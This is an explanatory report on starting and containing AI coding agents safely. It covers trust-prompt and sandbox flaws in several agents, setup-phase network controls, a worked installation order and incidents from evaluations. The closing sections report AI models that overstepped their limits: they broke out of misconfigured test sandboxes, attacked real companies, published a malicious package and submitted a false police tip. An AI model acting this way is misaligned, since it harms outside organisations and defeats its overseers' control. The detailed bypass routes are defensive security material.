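The flaw with the earliest fix involved Yarn, a program that downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs. Claude Code checked Yarn's version at start-up. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Yarn's configuration files could make this check run code from the project. The flaw affected only people who had Yarn installed.

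CVE-2025-59536 concerned tool servers. Claude Code was supposed to ask before starting any server that a project defined, but Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, found in *Caught in the Hook* that the servers could be approved in advance through the project's own settings. They tested this with a harmless command that opened the calculator, which appeared on top of the trust prompt before the user had answered it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) attributes the flaw to a bug in the prompt's implementation.

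CVE-2026-21852 could expose a user's API key without running any code from the project. A project could change the setting that determines where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the user could answer the trust prompt. If the project had named an attacker's server, the key went there even if the user then declined to trust the project. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that someone with a stolen key could also read and delete files that other developers had stored in the same Anthropic workspace.

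| Flaw | What could happen before the user agreed | Reported to Anthropic | Fix | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65099 | Yarn's version check ran project code | not stated | Version 1.0.39 | 19 November 2025 |
| CVE-2025-59536 | The project's tool servers started | 3 September 2025 | Version 1.0.111, 22 September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | The API key went to an address the project chose | 28 October 2025 | Version 2.0.65, 28 December 2025 according to Check Point | 21 January 2026 |

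The December date is probably wrong, because the later version 2.0.71 seems to have been available by 16 December. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* both list exploitation as "none", so there was no known attack when those two flaws became public.

In all three cases the prompt came too late. Had it appeared before the step in question, it would have protected a user who declined. Anthropic fixed the tool server problem by starting no servers until the user approves, whatever the project's settings contain. For the API key, Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Claude Code now sends no requests until the user has accepted the prompt. That change alone would still expose the key of a user who accepts. Utevsky's *TrustFall*, a report from the security company Adversa AI, describes the fix as a ban on changing the address from within a project, which would also protect users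 who accept.

Git commands can also run a project's code before the trust prompt. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry logged what the agent did before the prompt and found a routine Git command that checks for changed files. A project's Git configuration can name a helper program for that check, so the command could run the project's code. The same command had earlier let attackers get around the trust prompts in Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' code editors. Claude Code stopped running this command before the prompt in version 2.0.34. But version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the prompt, and Nizry found a way to exploit one of them, as well as two kinds of project setting that could run code before the prompt. Anthropic had closed all these routes by version 2.0.71. Nizry recommends moving everything that runs commands or loads risky settings to after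 the prompt, which avoids having to judge the commands one at a time.

A program can also skip the trust prompt entirely if it makes its decisions in the wrong order. According to OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), Claude Code read the project's settings before it determined whether to show the prompt. A project could select the mode that bypasses permission checks, and, as GitLab explains, the prompt then never appeared. If Claude Code had first established whether the user trusted the project, the project's setting could not have suppressed the prompt.

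### Agreeing without knowing to what

Donenfeld and Vanunu's first report to Anthropic, on 21 July 2025, was about code that ran after the user had agreed to trust the project. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, for example to tidy the code after each edit. The researchers put a hook in a project, started Claude Code and accepted the trust prompt. The prompt mentioned running files "with your permission", and Claude Code asked for confirmation before ordinary commands, so they expected it to ask again before running the hook, but the hook ran immediately.

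The prompt appeared before the hooks ran, but it was inadequate because it did not warn that they would run without further confirmation. Anthropic completed a more explicit warning on 26 August and published an advisory three days later.

Utevsky found in May 2026 that Claude Code's prompt no longer mentioned tool servers or offered to open the project without them. Utevsky compared it with the prompts of three other command-line agents. All four agents could start a project's tool servers as soon as the user accepted, and all four had acceptance selected by default. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, Cursor CLI gave a general warning about them, and Copilot CLI, like Claude Code, did not mention them.

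Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder has consented to the project's whole configuration. Utevsky does not dispute the company's right to set that policy, but doubts that the consent is informed. The prompt described access to files "here", while a tool server can read anything the user can, including login keys and other projects. By November 2026, Anthropic had documented a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers, though some sessions skip it.

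More detail helps only if it covers every way a project can run code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agent, Codex, requires a second review for hooks. Codex records a fingerprint of each hook's exact definition and skips the hook until the user has reviewed it, so a changed hook needs a new review. The fingerprint does not cover the contents of any script that the hook calls. Datadog's researchers also bypassed the review with a tool server, which started as soon as they trusted the project. In Claude Code, they used a project setting to make the agent's routine Git checks run a program from the project instead of Git. In both agents, the code ran after the researchers trusted the project but before they typed an instruction.

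A user's answer to the trust prompt can also become out of date. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that agents ask about a folder only once, although its files can change later. Datadog cites three malicious packages that added hooks to projects, and Claude Code then ran those hooks whenever a developer reopened the projects. GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) describes a different weakness, in which the trust check ran on time but a project could be disguised as a folder the user had already trusted.

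### Flaws in other coding agents

In comparable products, the trust check was more often missing than late:

| Product | What a project could do | What was wrong with the control | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | Start its tool servers at launch | Approval absent | OpenAI blocked the route in August 2025 |
| Cursor | Run a task when the user opened the folder | Trust check absent by default | Cursor said that users could turn the check on |
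| Gemini CLI, automated runs | Load settings that could run commands | Trust check absent, sandbox late | Google required explicit trust from April 2026 |
| Amazon Q | Start its tool servers | Specific approval absent | Amazon added a consent prompt in May 2026 |

Mill and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-61260* that a project could redirect Codex CLI to settings in the project's own folder. Codex then started the tool servers named in those settings without asking the user. OpenAI fixed this 13 days after Mill and Vanunu reported it by preventing the redirection. GitLab's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) lists version 0.23.0 as affected, but Mill and Vanunu say that version contains the fix, which they tested and found to work.

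Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, had a trust check, but Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) reports that the company shipped it turned off. Developers who never changed the setting saw no trust prompt. Leaving the check on by default, as Visual Studio Code does, would have been safer.

Accounts differ on whether a flaw in Amazon Q, a coding assistant, could be exploited before the user trusted a project's folder. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* states that the version for Visual Studio Code started a project's tool servers without prompting the user or checking whether they trusted the folder. The servers also received any cloud credentials in the developer's environment. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), an attack worked only if the user had trusted the folder when prompted. If so, a general trust prompt did appear before the servers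 started, but it was inadequate. In both accounts, Amazon Q did not ask the user about the tool servers themselves until Amazon's fix, released 22 days after Wiz's report.

Google's agent, Gemini CLI, had a trust check for interactive sessions. In automated runs, which often review code changes submitted by strangers, it trusted every folder automatically, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The advisory credits researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Novee's report that an attacker's commands ran on the host machine before the agent's sandbox had started. Starting the sandbox earlier might therefore have contained the commands even without a trust check, depending on what the sandbox restricted. Google's fix makes the agent ignore a project's settings until the operator has declared the folder trusted. Because the fix fails closed, some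 existing automated jobs lost their settings.

Nobody is present to answer a trust prompt in an automated run, so the decision to trust the project has to be made beforehand. According to Anthropic's documentation in August 2026, Claude Code skips trust verification when it runs non-interactively. Utevsky advises operators not to run it that way on strangers' code changes, and to keep production secrets off any machine that does.

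### Scripts that run before the agent starts

A trust prompt is part of the agent, so it cannot cover the agent's own installation. Many agents are distributed through npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript, which for years automatically ran any installation script included in a package.

On 17 February 2026, somebody used a compromised publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline, a coding agent. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) reports that it differed from the legitimate version 2.2.3 only in the file that describes the package, where an installation script had been added. The script installed OpenClaw, a second agent that the user had not asked for, before the user had started Cline. The release was current for about eight hours, until Cline's maintainers replaced it and marked it as deprecated. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the advisory rates the incident's severity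 as low.

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* links the compromised release to a prompt injection flaw in the AI system that sorted Cline's bug reports. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions for a model in text that it reads. Cline's users could not have foreseen this, and the agent's start-up order could not have protected them.

npm used to run installation scripts by default, although users could tell it to ignore them. Another package manager, pnpm, changed its default in January 2025, and npm followed in July 2026, according to Stéphane Robert's blog. From version 12, npm runs scripts from a project's dependencies only if the user has allowed them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. The user can review the scripts and save the list of approved ones with the project. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*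 (2026) states that npm also blocks an automatic compilation step that could run even when a package contained no explicit script.

Blocking these scripts does not make a malicious package safe. Whoever released the false version of Cline could have changed the agent itself, and the altered code would have run when the user started it. But blocking the scripts gives the user time to put the agent in a sandbox before any of the package's code runs.

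### When people approve by habit

Correct order protects only people who sometimes decline. Suppose N users open a malicious project and a fraction d of them refuse to trust it. If the project's code runs before the prompt, all N are exposed. If the prompt comes first, the number is

(1 − d)N

The best evidence on how often people refuse comes from permission prompts, which ask about single actions during a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced the text of one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50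 or more prompts.

If d were also 0.136 for trust prompts, putting the prompt first would still leave about 86 of every 100 users exposed. The real d could well be higher. A trust prompt appears once per folder, so people have less opportunity to tire of it, and the testers were not risking their own machines or code. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces the prompts. But fatigue cannot fully explain the low d, because even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

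Part of the problem may be that prompts tell users too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes prompts so uninformative that the user is essentially guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not make the effects of a command clear. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests that they look harder at larger, more readable proposals, though some may simply have wanted a different plan.

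Approval also rises with practice in code review, a slower and more deliberate task. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote fewer detailed comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general loosening of standards is unlikely to explain the rise, though better code from the agents could explain some of it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than greater trust in the agent.

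Attackers can also persuade an attentive user to trust a project. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters asked developers to download and trust a project as part of a job application. After the developers answered the trust prompt, Visual Studio Code ran a task from the project. The victims had been deceived about whose project it was.

In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace most permission prompts with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. But a hook or tool server that starts with the project runs without any action by the agent for auto mode to review. Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no sensitive credentials. The project's code may still run there, but there is little for it to steal, even if the user accepts every prompt.

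## In what order should an agent be set up?

A disposable environment starts almost empty. Before an agent can work on a project there, someone has to install the project's packages and test tools, mostly from the internet. The agent may not need the internet afterwards. Several companies therefore divide a session into a setup phase, when scripts prepare the environment, and an agent phase, when the model acts in it. They differ in what they restrict in each phase and in whether the agent starts if setup fails.

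### Two phases in the cloud

Codex cloud, the hosted version of OpenAI's coding agent, separates the phases most sharply. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run with full internet access, and the agent starts when they finish. Users can give the scripts secrets, such as the key to a private package store. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that OpenAI removes these secrets before the agent phase and keeps that phase offline unless the user enables internet access. Both restrictions are in place before the model's first action, so there is an exposure window only if setup is counted. The window for the network restriction then lasts as long as the setup.

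Claude Code's cloud sessions use the same level of network access for installation and for the agent's work. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a default level called Trusted, which permits package stores, code-hosting sites and other listed services. A malicious installation script therefore can't contact arbitrary servers, as it could in Codex cloud. But the list includes every address under amazonaws.com, where anybody can rent storage, so an attacker might still be able to receive data there. The agent also keeps access that only the installation needed. A user probably can't install packages first and then switch the network off, because changing the permitted hosts makes the setup script run again, and the installation fails without a network.

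GitHub puts a firewall around its Copilot cloud agent by default, but warns that it covers only processes the agent starts through its Bash tool, which runs shell commands. It does not cover the setup steps or any MCP tool servers. A malicious package could use a setup step to start a background program, whose connection would stay unrestricted while the agent worked because the firewall would never apply to it.

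OpenAI also rents out environments for agents that developers build themselves. The service installs packages and copies files, runs the developer's setup commands in order, and then starts the agent. OpenAI says the agent does not start if a setup command fails. Anthropic's cloud sessions don't start after a failed setup script either. In OpenAI's environments, network access is on by default. Developers can turn it off or limit it to a maximum of 100 named hosts, but it is unclear whether the limit applies while the setup commands run.

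GitHub announced in July 2025 that its Copilot coding agent would start even if a setup step failed, so that a faulty step would not block a team (*Copilot coding agent*, 2025). The agent skips the remaining steps and works in the environment as it stands (GitHub, *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*). This is reasonable if the failed step was installing a code formatter. But if the step was supposed to start a monitoring program or an extra firewall, the agent runs without it, so a team should not rely on a Copilot setup step for containment.

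GitHub is stricter about machines that a company runs itself, where Copilot's firewall does not work. On those machines, GitHub blocks the agent until the user turns the firewall off. GitHub tells users to set up their own network controls before disabling the firewall, which is a safe order.

### Anthropic's reference container

A developer can have similar phases on a local machine by running the agent in a development container, or dev container. Files in the project define this container, and a code editor connects to it. Anthropic publishes one for Claude Code that includes a firewall. Anthropic calls it a working example, not a maintained base image, and suggests copying it into other projects. It starts in this order:

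1. Docker builds the image, which contains the operating system, the development tools and Claude Code.
2. The container starts with ordinary network access. The project's files are attached to it, and so is a storage volume for Claude Code's settings and login token.
3. The configuration runs a firewall script as its postStartCommand, a command that runs after every start.
4. The script works out which addresses to permit, blocks other traffic and tests the result.
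5. The editor connects, and the user opens a terminal and starts Claude Code.

The firewall therefore takes effect after the container starts, but the editor waits for it because the configuration sets `waitFor` to `postStartCommand`. By default, an editor waits only for an earlier command, according to Development Containers' *Dev Container metadata reference*. Without this setting, a user could start the agent while the firewall script was still running.

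Docker installs all the software in the image, including Claude Code, before the firewall exists, as the list of files in Anthropic's *Development containers* shows. The unmodified example runs almost nothing besides the firewall script between the container's start and the end of that script, but a team that adapts the example can easily change this. The dev container format has three commands for finishing a new container, and all of them run before the postStartCommand, which runs the firewall script. If the team uses one of these commands to install its project's packages, the packages' code runs on an open network. After a rebuild, the login token is there too, because the storage volume survives rebuilding.

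The script needs the network to download GitHub's address ranges and look up eight other services, and only then sets the rule that drops all other traffic. If the download or a lookup fails, the script stops with an error before it reaches that rule, and the container keeps its open network. The dev container format skips any later commands after such a failure, but Development Containers does not state that the editor must refuse to connect. Whether the example fails open may therefore depend on the editor. A safer script would first block everything except name lookups and GitHub, so that the same error would leave the container with almost no network access.

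At the end, the script tries to reach example.com, which should fail, and GitHub, which should succeed, and reports an error if either result is wrong. This test misses some outbound routes that the rules leave open. The script permits outbound SSH and name lookups to any address, so a program could use them to send data out. An older description by Anthropic confirms that the firewall permits both. The script also sets no rules for IPv6. According to OpenAI's *Containerized Development* (2026), OpenAI's optional secure container for Codex also installs its firewall at start-up, but it blocks IPv6 so that traffic can't bypass the list of permitted sites. The gaps in the script's rules make its firewall inadequate, and loading it sooner would not close them.

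In a stricter design that Anthropic describes, the operator creates the container with no network. Programs inside can reach other machines only through a proxy on the host, which can enforce a list of permitted sites, add credentials and log the traffic. The restriction applies from the moment the container starts, so there is no exposure window. If the proxy crashes, programs in the container can't reach other machines.

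In all five products below, the model is inactive during setup.

| Product | Network during setup | Network while the model acts | Secrets | If a setup step fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | Full internet access | Off by default | Available during setup, then removed | Not stated |
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot's firewall does not apply | Listed sites for shell commands; tool servers unrestricted by the firewall | Setup has its own permissions; the agent gets a separate token | Agent starts anyway |
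| OpenAI's hosted environments | Not stated | On by default; the developer can limit it | The agent's code can read variables; a vault keeps secrets outside | Agent does not start |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | Listed sites by default | Same as during setup | No secrets store; GitHub credentials stay outside | Session does not start |
| Anthropic's reference container | Open until the firewall script finishes | Listed sites, plus SSH and name lookups | User signs in after the first build; the token is present at later starts | Later commands do not run; the editor may still connect |

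### What an open setup phase leaves behind

Closing the network after setup does not undo what happened during it. If Codex cloud installs a malicious package for a project, the package's installation script can read the secrets and send them out immediately, because the setup phase has both secrets and network access. OpenAI later removes the secrets, which protects them from the model and from anyone who tricks the model, but not from this package. A setup script may also write a secret to a file, as some package managers do when a user logs in, and that copy could still be there in the agent phase.

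The package itself stays in the environment. With the network off, it can't send anything out, but it can still change files. If it is one of the project's test tools, it could add a few lines to the agent's code, and the user might accept them as the agent's work. It could also contain text meant for the model. OpenAI gives a package's README as an example of untrusted content that can carry a prompt injection. If the user has enabled internet access for the agent phase, the package may be able to use that too.

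An operator can lower the risk by ordering the steps within the setup phase:

1. Download the packages with the key to the private store, but with installation scripts switched off.
2. Remove the key.
3. Disconnect the network.
4. Run the installation scripts that the project needs.

This order protects the key because no code from the packages runs while the key is present. Step 3 is not always possible, because some installation scripts download more files. In that case, the operator can allow access to only the sites those scripts need. A malicious package can still tamper with the project, so the user has to review the agent's code as carefully as before.

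### A worked installation

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in one of its projects. The agent needs to reach its model provider and read the company's bug tracker, and it may turn out to need other sites. The operator uses the design with a host proxy and proceeds as follows:

build the image → deny egress → start logging → test a forbidden connection → add narrow credentials → start the agent → widen access on evidence

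Each arrow means that the step on the left has to finish first.

| Arrow | Reason |
|---|---|
| Build the image → deny egress | The build has to download packages, and it needs no production secrets |
| Deny egress → start logging | The log has to reach its destination under the final network rules |
| Start logging → test | One forbidden attempt can then check both the block and the log |
| Test → add credentials | The environment holds nothing worth stealing until the block has worked |
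| Add credentials → start the agent | The agent can't reach the model or the bug tracker without them |
| Start the agent → widen access | Only real work shows which permissions are missing |

The arrows are not equally important for security. If the operator reverses the first or the fifth, the build or the agent simply fails. The second is the weakest, because starting the log early does little harm if somebody checks it again under the final rules. That check can matter because Codex sends no activity logs by default. OpenAI also notes that when the command-line version runs with the network off, logs can't reach an outside collector unless the user permits that destination. In the worked installation, the proxy can log every request from outside the container, so the agent can't alter that record from inside.

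The test has to run under the same restrictions as the agent's own commands. In Copilot, a connection attempted from a setup step could succeed even with a working firewall, because the firewall doesn't apply to setup steps. Similarly, commands that a user types at Claude Code's "!" prompt usually run outside its local sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to ask Claude to run the test commands instead. Codex has a command that runs any program in its sandbox, so users can test the sandbox without the model.

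If only the agent can run the test, the operator can start the agent once with a made-up project and a limited test account. Trying to reach one forbidden site is not enough. A container with no working network would pass that test, so the operator should also try a permitted site, then repeat the forbidden attempt over SSH, over IPv6 and through each tool server.

The fourth arrow protects the credentials. Suppose the operator forgets the setting that removes the container's network, and a package in the image contains code that looks for keys. The times are invented:

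| Time | Test before credentials | Credentials before test |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The container starts with an open network | The container starts with an open network |
| 10:01 | The forbidden connection succeeds, so the operator stops | The operator adds the bug tracker's key |
| 10:02 | The operator corrects the setting and repeats the test | The package finds the key and sends it out |
| 10:05 | The operator adds the key | The forbidden connection succeeds, and the operator corrects the setting |

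Both operators made the same mistake and found it with the same test. The first lost nothing important. The second had fixed the network setting by 10:05 but also had to cancel the key and find out whether anybody had used it. Testing at 10:02 would hardly have helped, since the malicious Axios library needed only two seconds.

The credentials should be narrow because the test can't cover every route. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that the agent's code can read any key inside its environment, and recommends keeping other companies' credentials outside and having a broker add them to approved requests. In this installation the proxy can be the broker, so the agent can use the bug tracker without the container ever holding the tracker's key. If the key permits only reading bug reports for one project, a hijacked agent can't delete reports or read those of other projects. The proxy needs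 credentials of its own, but the operator can supply them before any of the agent's code runs.

### Widening access on evidence

Parts of the agent's first tasks will probably fail, and the log will record what the rules blocked. According to GitHub, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed code change, giving the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. OpenAI (2026) reports that, for its own staff's use of Codex, it permits expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It uses the logs to see how often these restrictions block or interrupt Codex and where the rollout needs tuning.

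A blocked request may come from a malicious package, so the operator has to work out why the task needs it before allowing the site. For example, a request to the company's own server makes sense if the agent was running project tests that download sample data from there. If nobody can explain the request, it should stay blocked.

The operator can also grant less access than the agent requested. Codex cloud lets users restrict internet access to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch data rather than submit it. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a program can still hide a short secret in the address it requests. Data could leak through any permitted site, so Anthropic advises permitting as few sites as the work allows.

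### How a closed window reopens

A firewall inside a container may not survive a restart. infrashift's *Egress Filter*, the documentation for a dev container add-on, explains that a script has to reload the rules each time. Anthropic's example also reloads them at every start, so its exposure window reopens each time. Later starts can expose more than the first because the login token and the agent's earlier work are already there. Some copies of the example load the firewall with postCreateCommand, which runs only when a container is new. These containers have no firewall after their first restart, even though they passed the test when they were new.

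A saved environment can also carry a malicious package into later sessions. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic runs the setup script once, saves a snapshot of the files and starts later sessions from that snapshot, which expires after roughly seven days. If the script installed a malicious package, a team that starts 30 sessions a day could start about 200 with the package already installed before the snapshot expires.

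The snapshot keeps files but not running programs. A monitoring program started by the setup script would therefore run only in the first session, and a firewall test in the script would run only once. Anthropic suggests starting background programs with a hook at the beginning of each session. Hooks run after Claude Code has launched, so a monitor started this way would miss Claude Code's first actions.

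Updates can change a program after the operator has tested it, and Claude Code updates itself inside a dev container by default. A new version may treat an old setting differently. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could override a user's choice to forbid commands from running outside the local sandbox, according to Anthropic. That update and the fixes to Claude Code's trust prompt closed gaps, so refusing all updates would be a mistake. An operator can turn off automatic updates, test each new version in a spare environment and then install it promptly.

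Moving an agent to another machine can remove a control even if the agent itself doesn't change. For example, Claude Code's local sandbox is off by default and depends on other software on Linux. If a user has turned the sandbox on but that software is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set failIfUnavailable, which makes the program exit. An operator who copies the settings to a new machine should include failIfUnavailable and repeat the test there.

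New tools may use a route that the first test did not cover. Claude Code's local sandbox restricts shell commands, but tool servers and hooks run outside it. In its cloud sessions, connectors to outside services work even if their sites are not on the permitted list, because their traffic passes through Anthropic's servers. In OpenAI's hosted environments, a tool server that runs inside the environment currently needs full outbound access, so a developer who adds one has to open the network for the agent's commands too. The operator should therefore test each new tool before giving it credentials.

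### The cost in time and broken builds

The vendors publish time limits for setup. Anthropic asks users to keep scripts under roughly five minutes so that it can save the snapshot, and GitHub allows up to 59 minutes. They do not report how often setups fail, but a simple calculation shows why GitHub chose to start the agent anyway. Suppose a script makes 20 downloads, and each fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fails is

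1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

If any failure stops the session, a team that starts 30 sessions a day loses five or six of them. A saved environment reduces the loss considerably, because the script then runs about once a week, but it also brings the problems of old snapshots.

A better compromise is to let setup continue after some failures but not others. Anthropic suggests adding "|| true" to noncritical commands so that the script continues if one fails. An operator can do this for a code formatter, but adding it to the firewall test would make a failed test count as a success, and the agent would start without that protection.

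Restricting the network breaks some builds. OpenAI expects users to need some trial and error to work out which sites to allow, and provides a list of common package registries to shorten the process. Some tools also fail behind a proxy. Anthropic says that Bun, a JavaScript tool, has trouble downloading packages through the proxy in Anthropic's cloud sessions.

The reference container can break a build that worked an hour earlier, because its script looks up each permitted site's address only when the container starts. If a site later moves to another address, the firewall blocks it. Running the script again in the same container would probably fail, because the rule that drops traffic would still be in force and would block the download of GitHub's addresses. The user then has to restart the container, which clears the rules and briefly reopens the exposure window.

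An operator with little time could start with a vendor's ready-made list of permitted sites, because maintaining a list takes work for as long as the agent is in use. They could still check before every session that the firewall blocks a forbidden connection, which takes seconds. The vendor's list would permit more sites than the project needs, but the operator would know that the firewall was working before adding any credentials.

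## Are AI agents contained during early testing?

Checking the network before an agent starts matters most with a new model, because its developer does not yet know what it will do. Developers also tend to test new models without some of the protections customers later get, such as classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's activity for signs of misuse. A classifier that blocks hacking would stop the developer from measuring how well the model can hack. A realistic test may also use live websites, working accounts or real data, so that a mistake affects people outside the test.

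Tests can be safer than finished products in other ways. Anthropic runs its hacking tests on separate machines that cannot reach its sensitive internal systems or its customers' data. This protects Anthropic and its customers, but not other people whose machines the model can reach over the internet.

### Tests that were meant to be offline

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had broken into the systems of a total of three outside organisations.

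The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. However, Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments, had misunderstood each other, and the environments had a live internet connection that neither company knew about.

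In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

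In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it because Anthropic had not realised that those runs also had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did and wrote in each run) and found no other case as severe.

The isolation in these tests never took effect. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. An earlier check could have revealed the problem, and Anthropic lists validating every route to the internet before the tests began among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. Trying a forbidden connection takes seconds, while the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. The testers would have had to try one from every machine in the exercise,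 because Claude could also go online from machines it reached during the test.

Environments other than Irregular's also had mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent internal tests found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None of them led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

Nearly all of the delay in finding the incidents came from Anthropic starting its search late. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The earliest of those three dated from April, and the January run went unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything either.

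A second possible safeguard was the model's own judgement. In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real systems because they took them for part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, having concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated. Anthropic had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, changing the evidence in front of them:

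- **Mythos 5** behaved much the same when the changes made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Opus 4.7** had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. With added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often.
- **The research model** continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

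An accurate prompt might therefore have restrained some models, but it would have been a poor substitute for a closed network.

### Ordinary tasks on real websites

After the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic extended its search to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately gave it live access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the findings into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

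Anthropic did not name most of the organisations, partly at their request. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, mentions a university's server and a state agency's database. Rijo also notes that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected, so the four categories could cover a few cases or many. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

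The best-documented case involves the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026, it reached a police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who found it in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it. The police said in a statement that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators" and that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

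Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip, so Anthropic took at most 81 days to detect it. The tip was marked as spam, which limited the harm, but this happened on the police's side. Because the pages were selected at random, the testers could not have relied on judging each site in advance. They would have needed a general rule against submitting forms, and the published accounts don't mention one, so it probably didn't exist.

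In a second case, which is harder to judge, Claude submitted forms to an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission, according to Fortune. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August 2026, after practice environments had failed to load. Anthropic has not named the site, so these details are uncertain. If they are right, the test failed open, much like a server that joins the network after its firewall has failed to start. This would point to an ordering error only if the practice site was slow to load, rather than never loading at all. In either case, blocking the real site from the start would have ended the run harmlessly.

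*Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection among the tasks, which were not hacking exercises. It reports Anthropic's view that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But users give agents vague tasks every day, so a model that behaves well only with precise instructions will cause similar trouble after release.

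Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The operator in the worked installation follows the same order, testing the control before giving the agent anything it could misuse. The decision became public about eleven weeks after Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, and if Cross's dates are right, Claude sent some of the visa forms in between. According to Rijo, Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in the report. The tools needed to pass this test, but it was an easy one because Anthropic already knew what they had to catch.

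### Open on purpose, or closed and broken

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a capture-the-flag exercise. This was AISI's usual practice for cybersecurity tests at the time, but it has since stopped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its generally available models were off.

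Nine in 43 is about 21%. If each run carried that risk independently, ten runs would have a 90% chance of producing at least one such incident:

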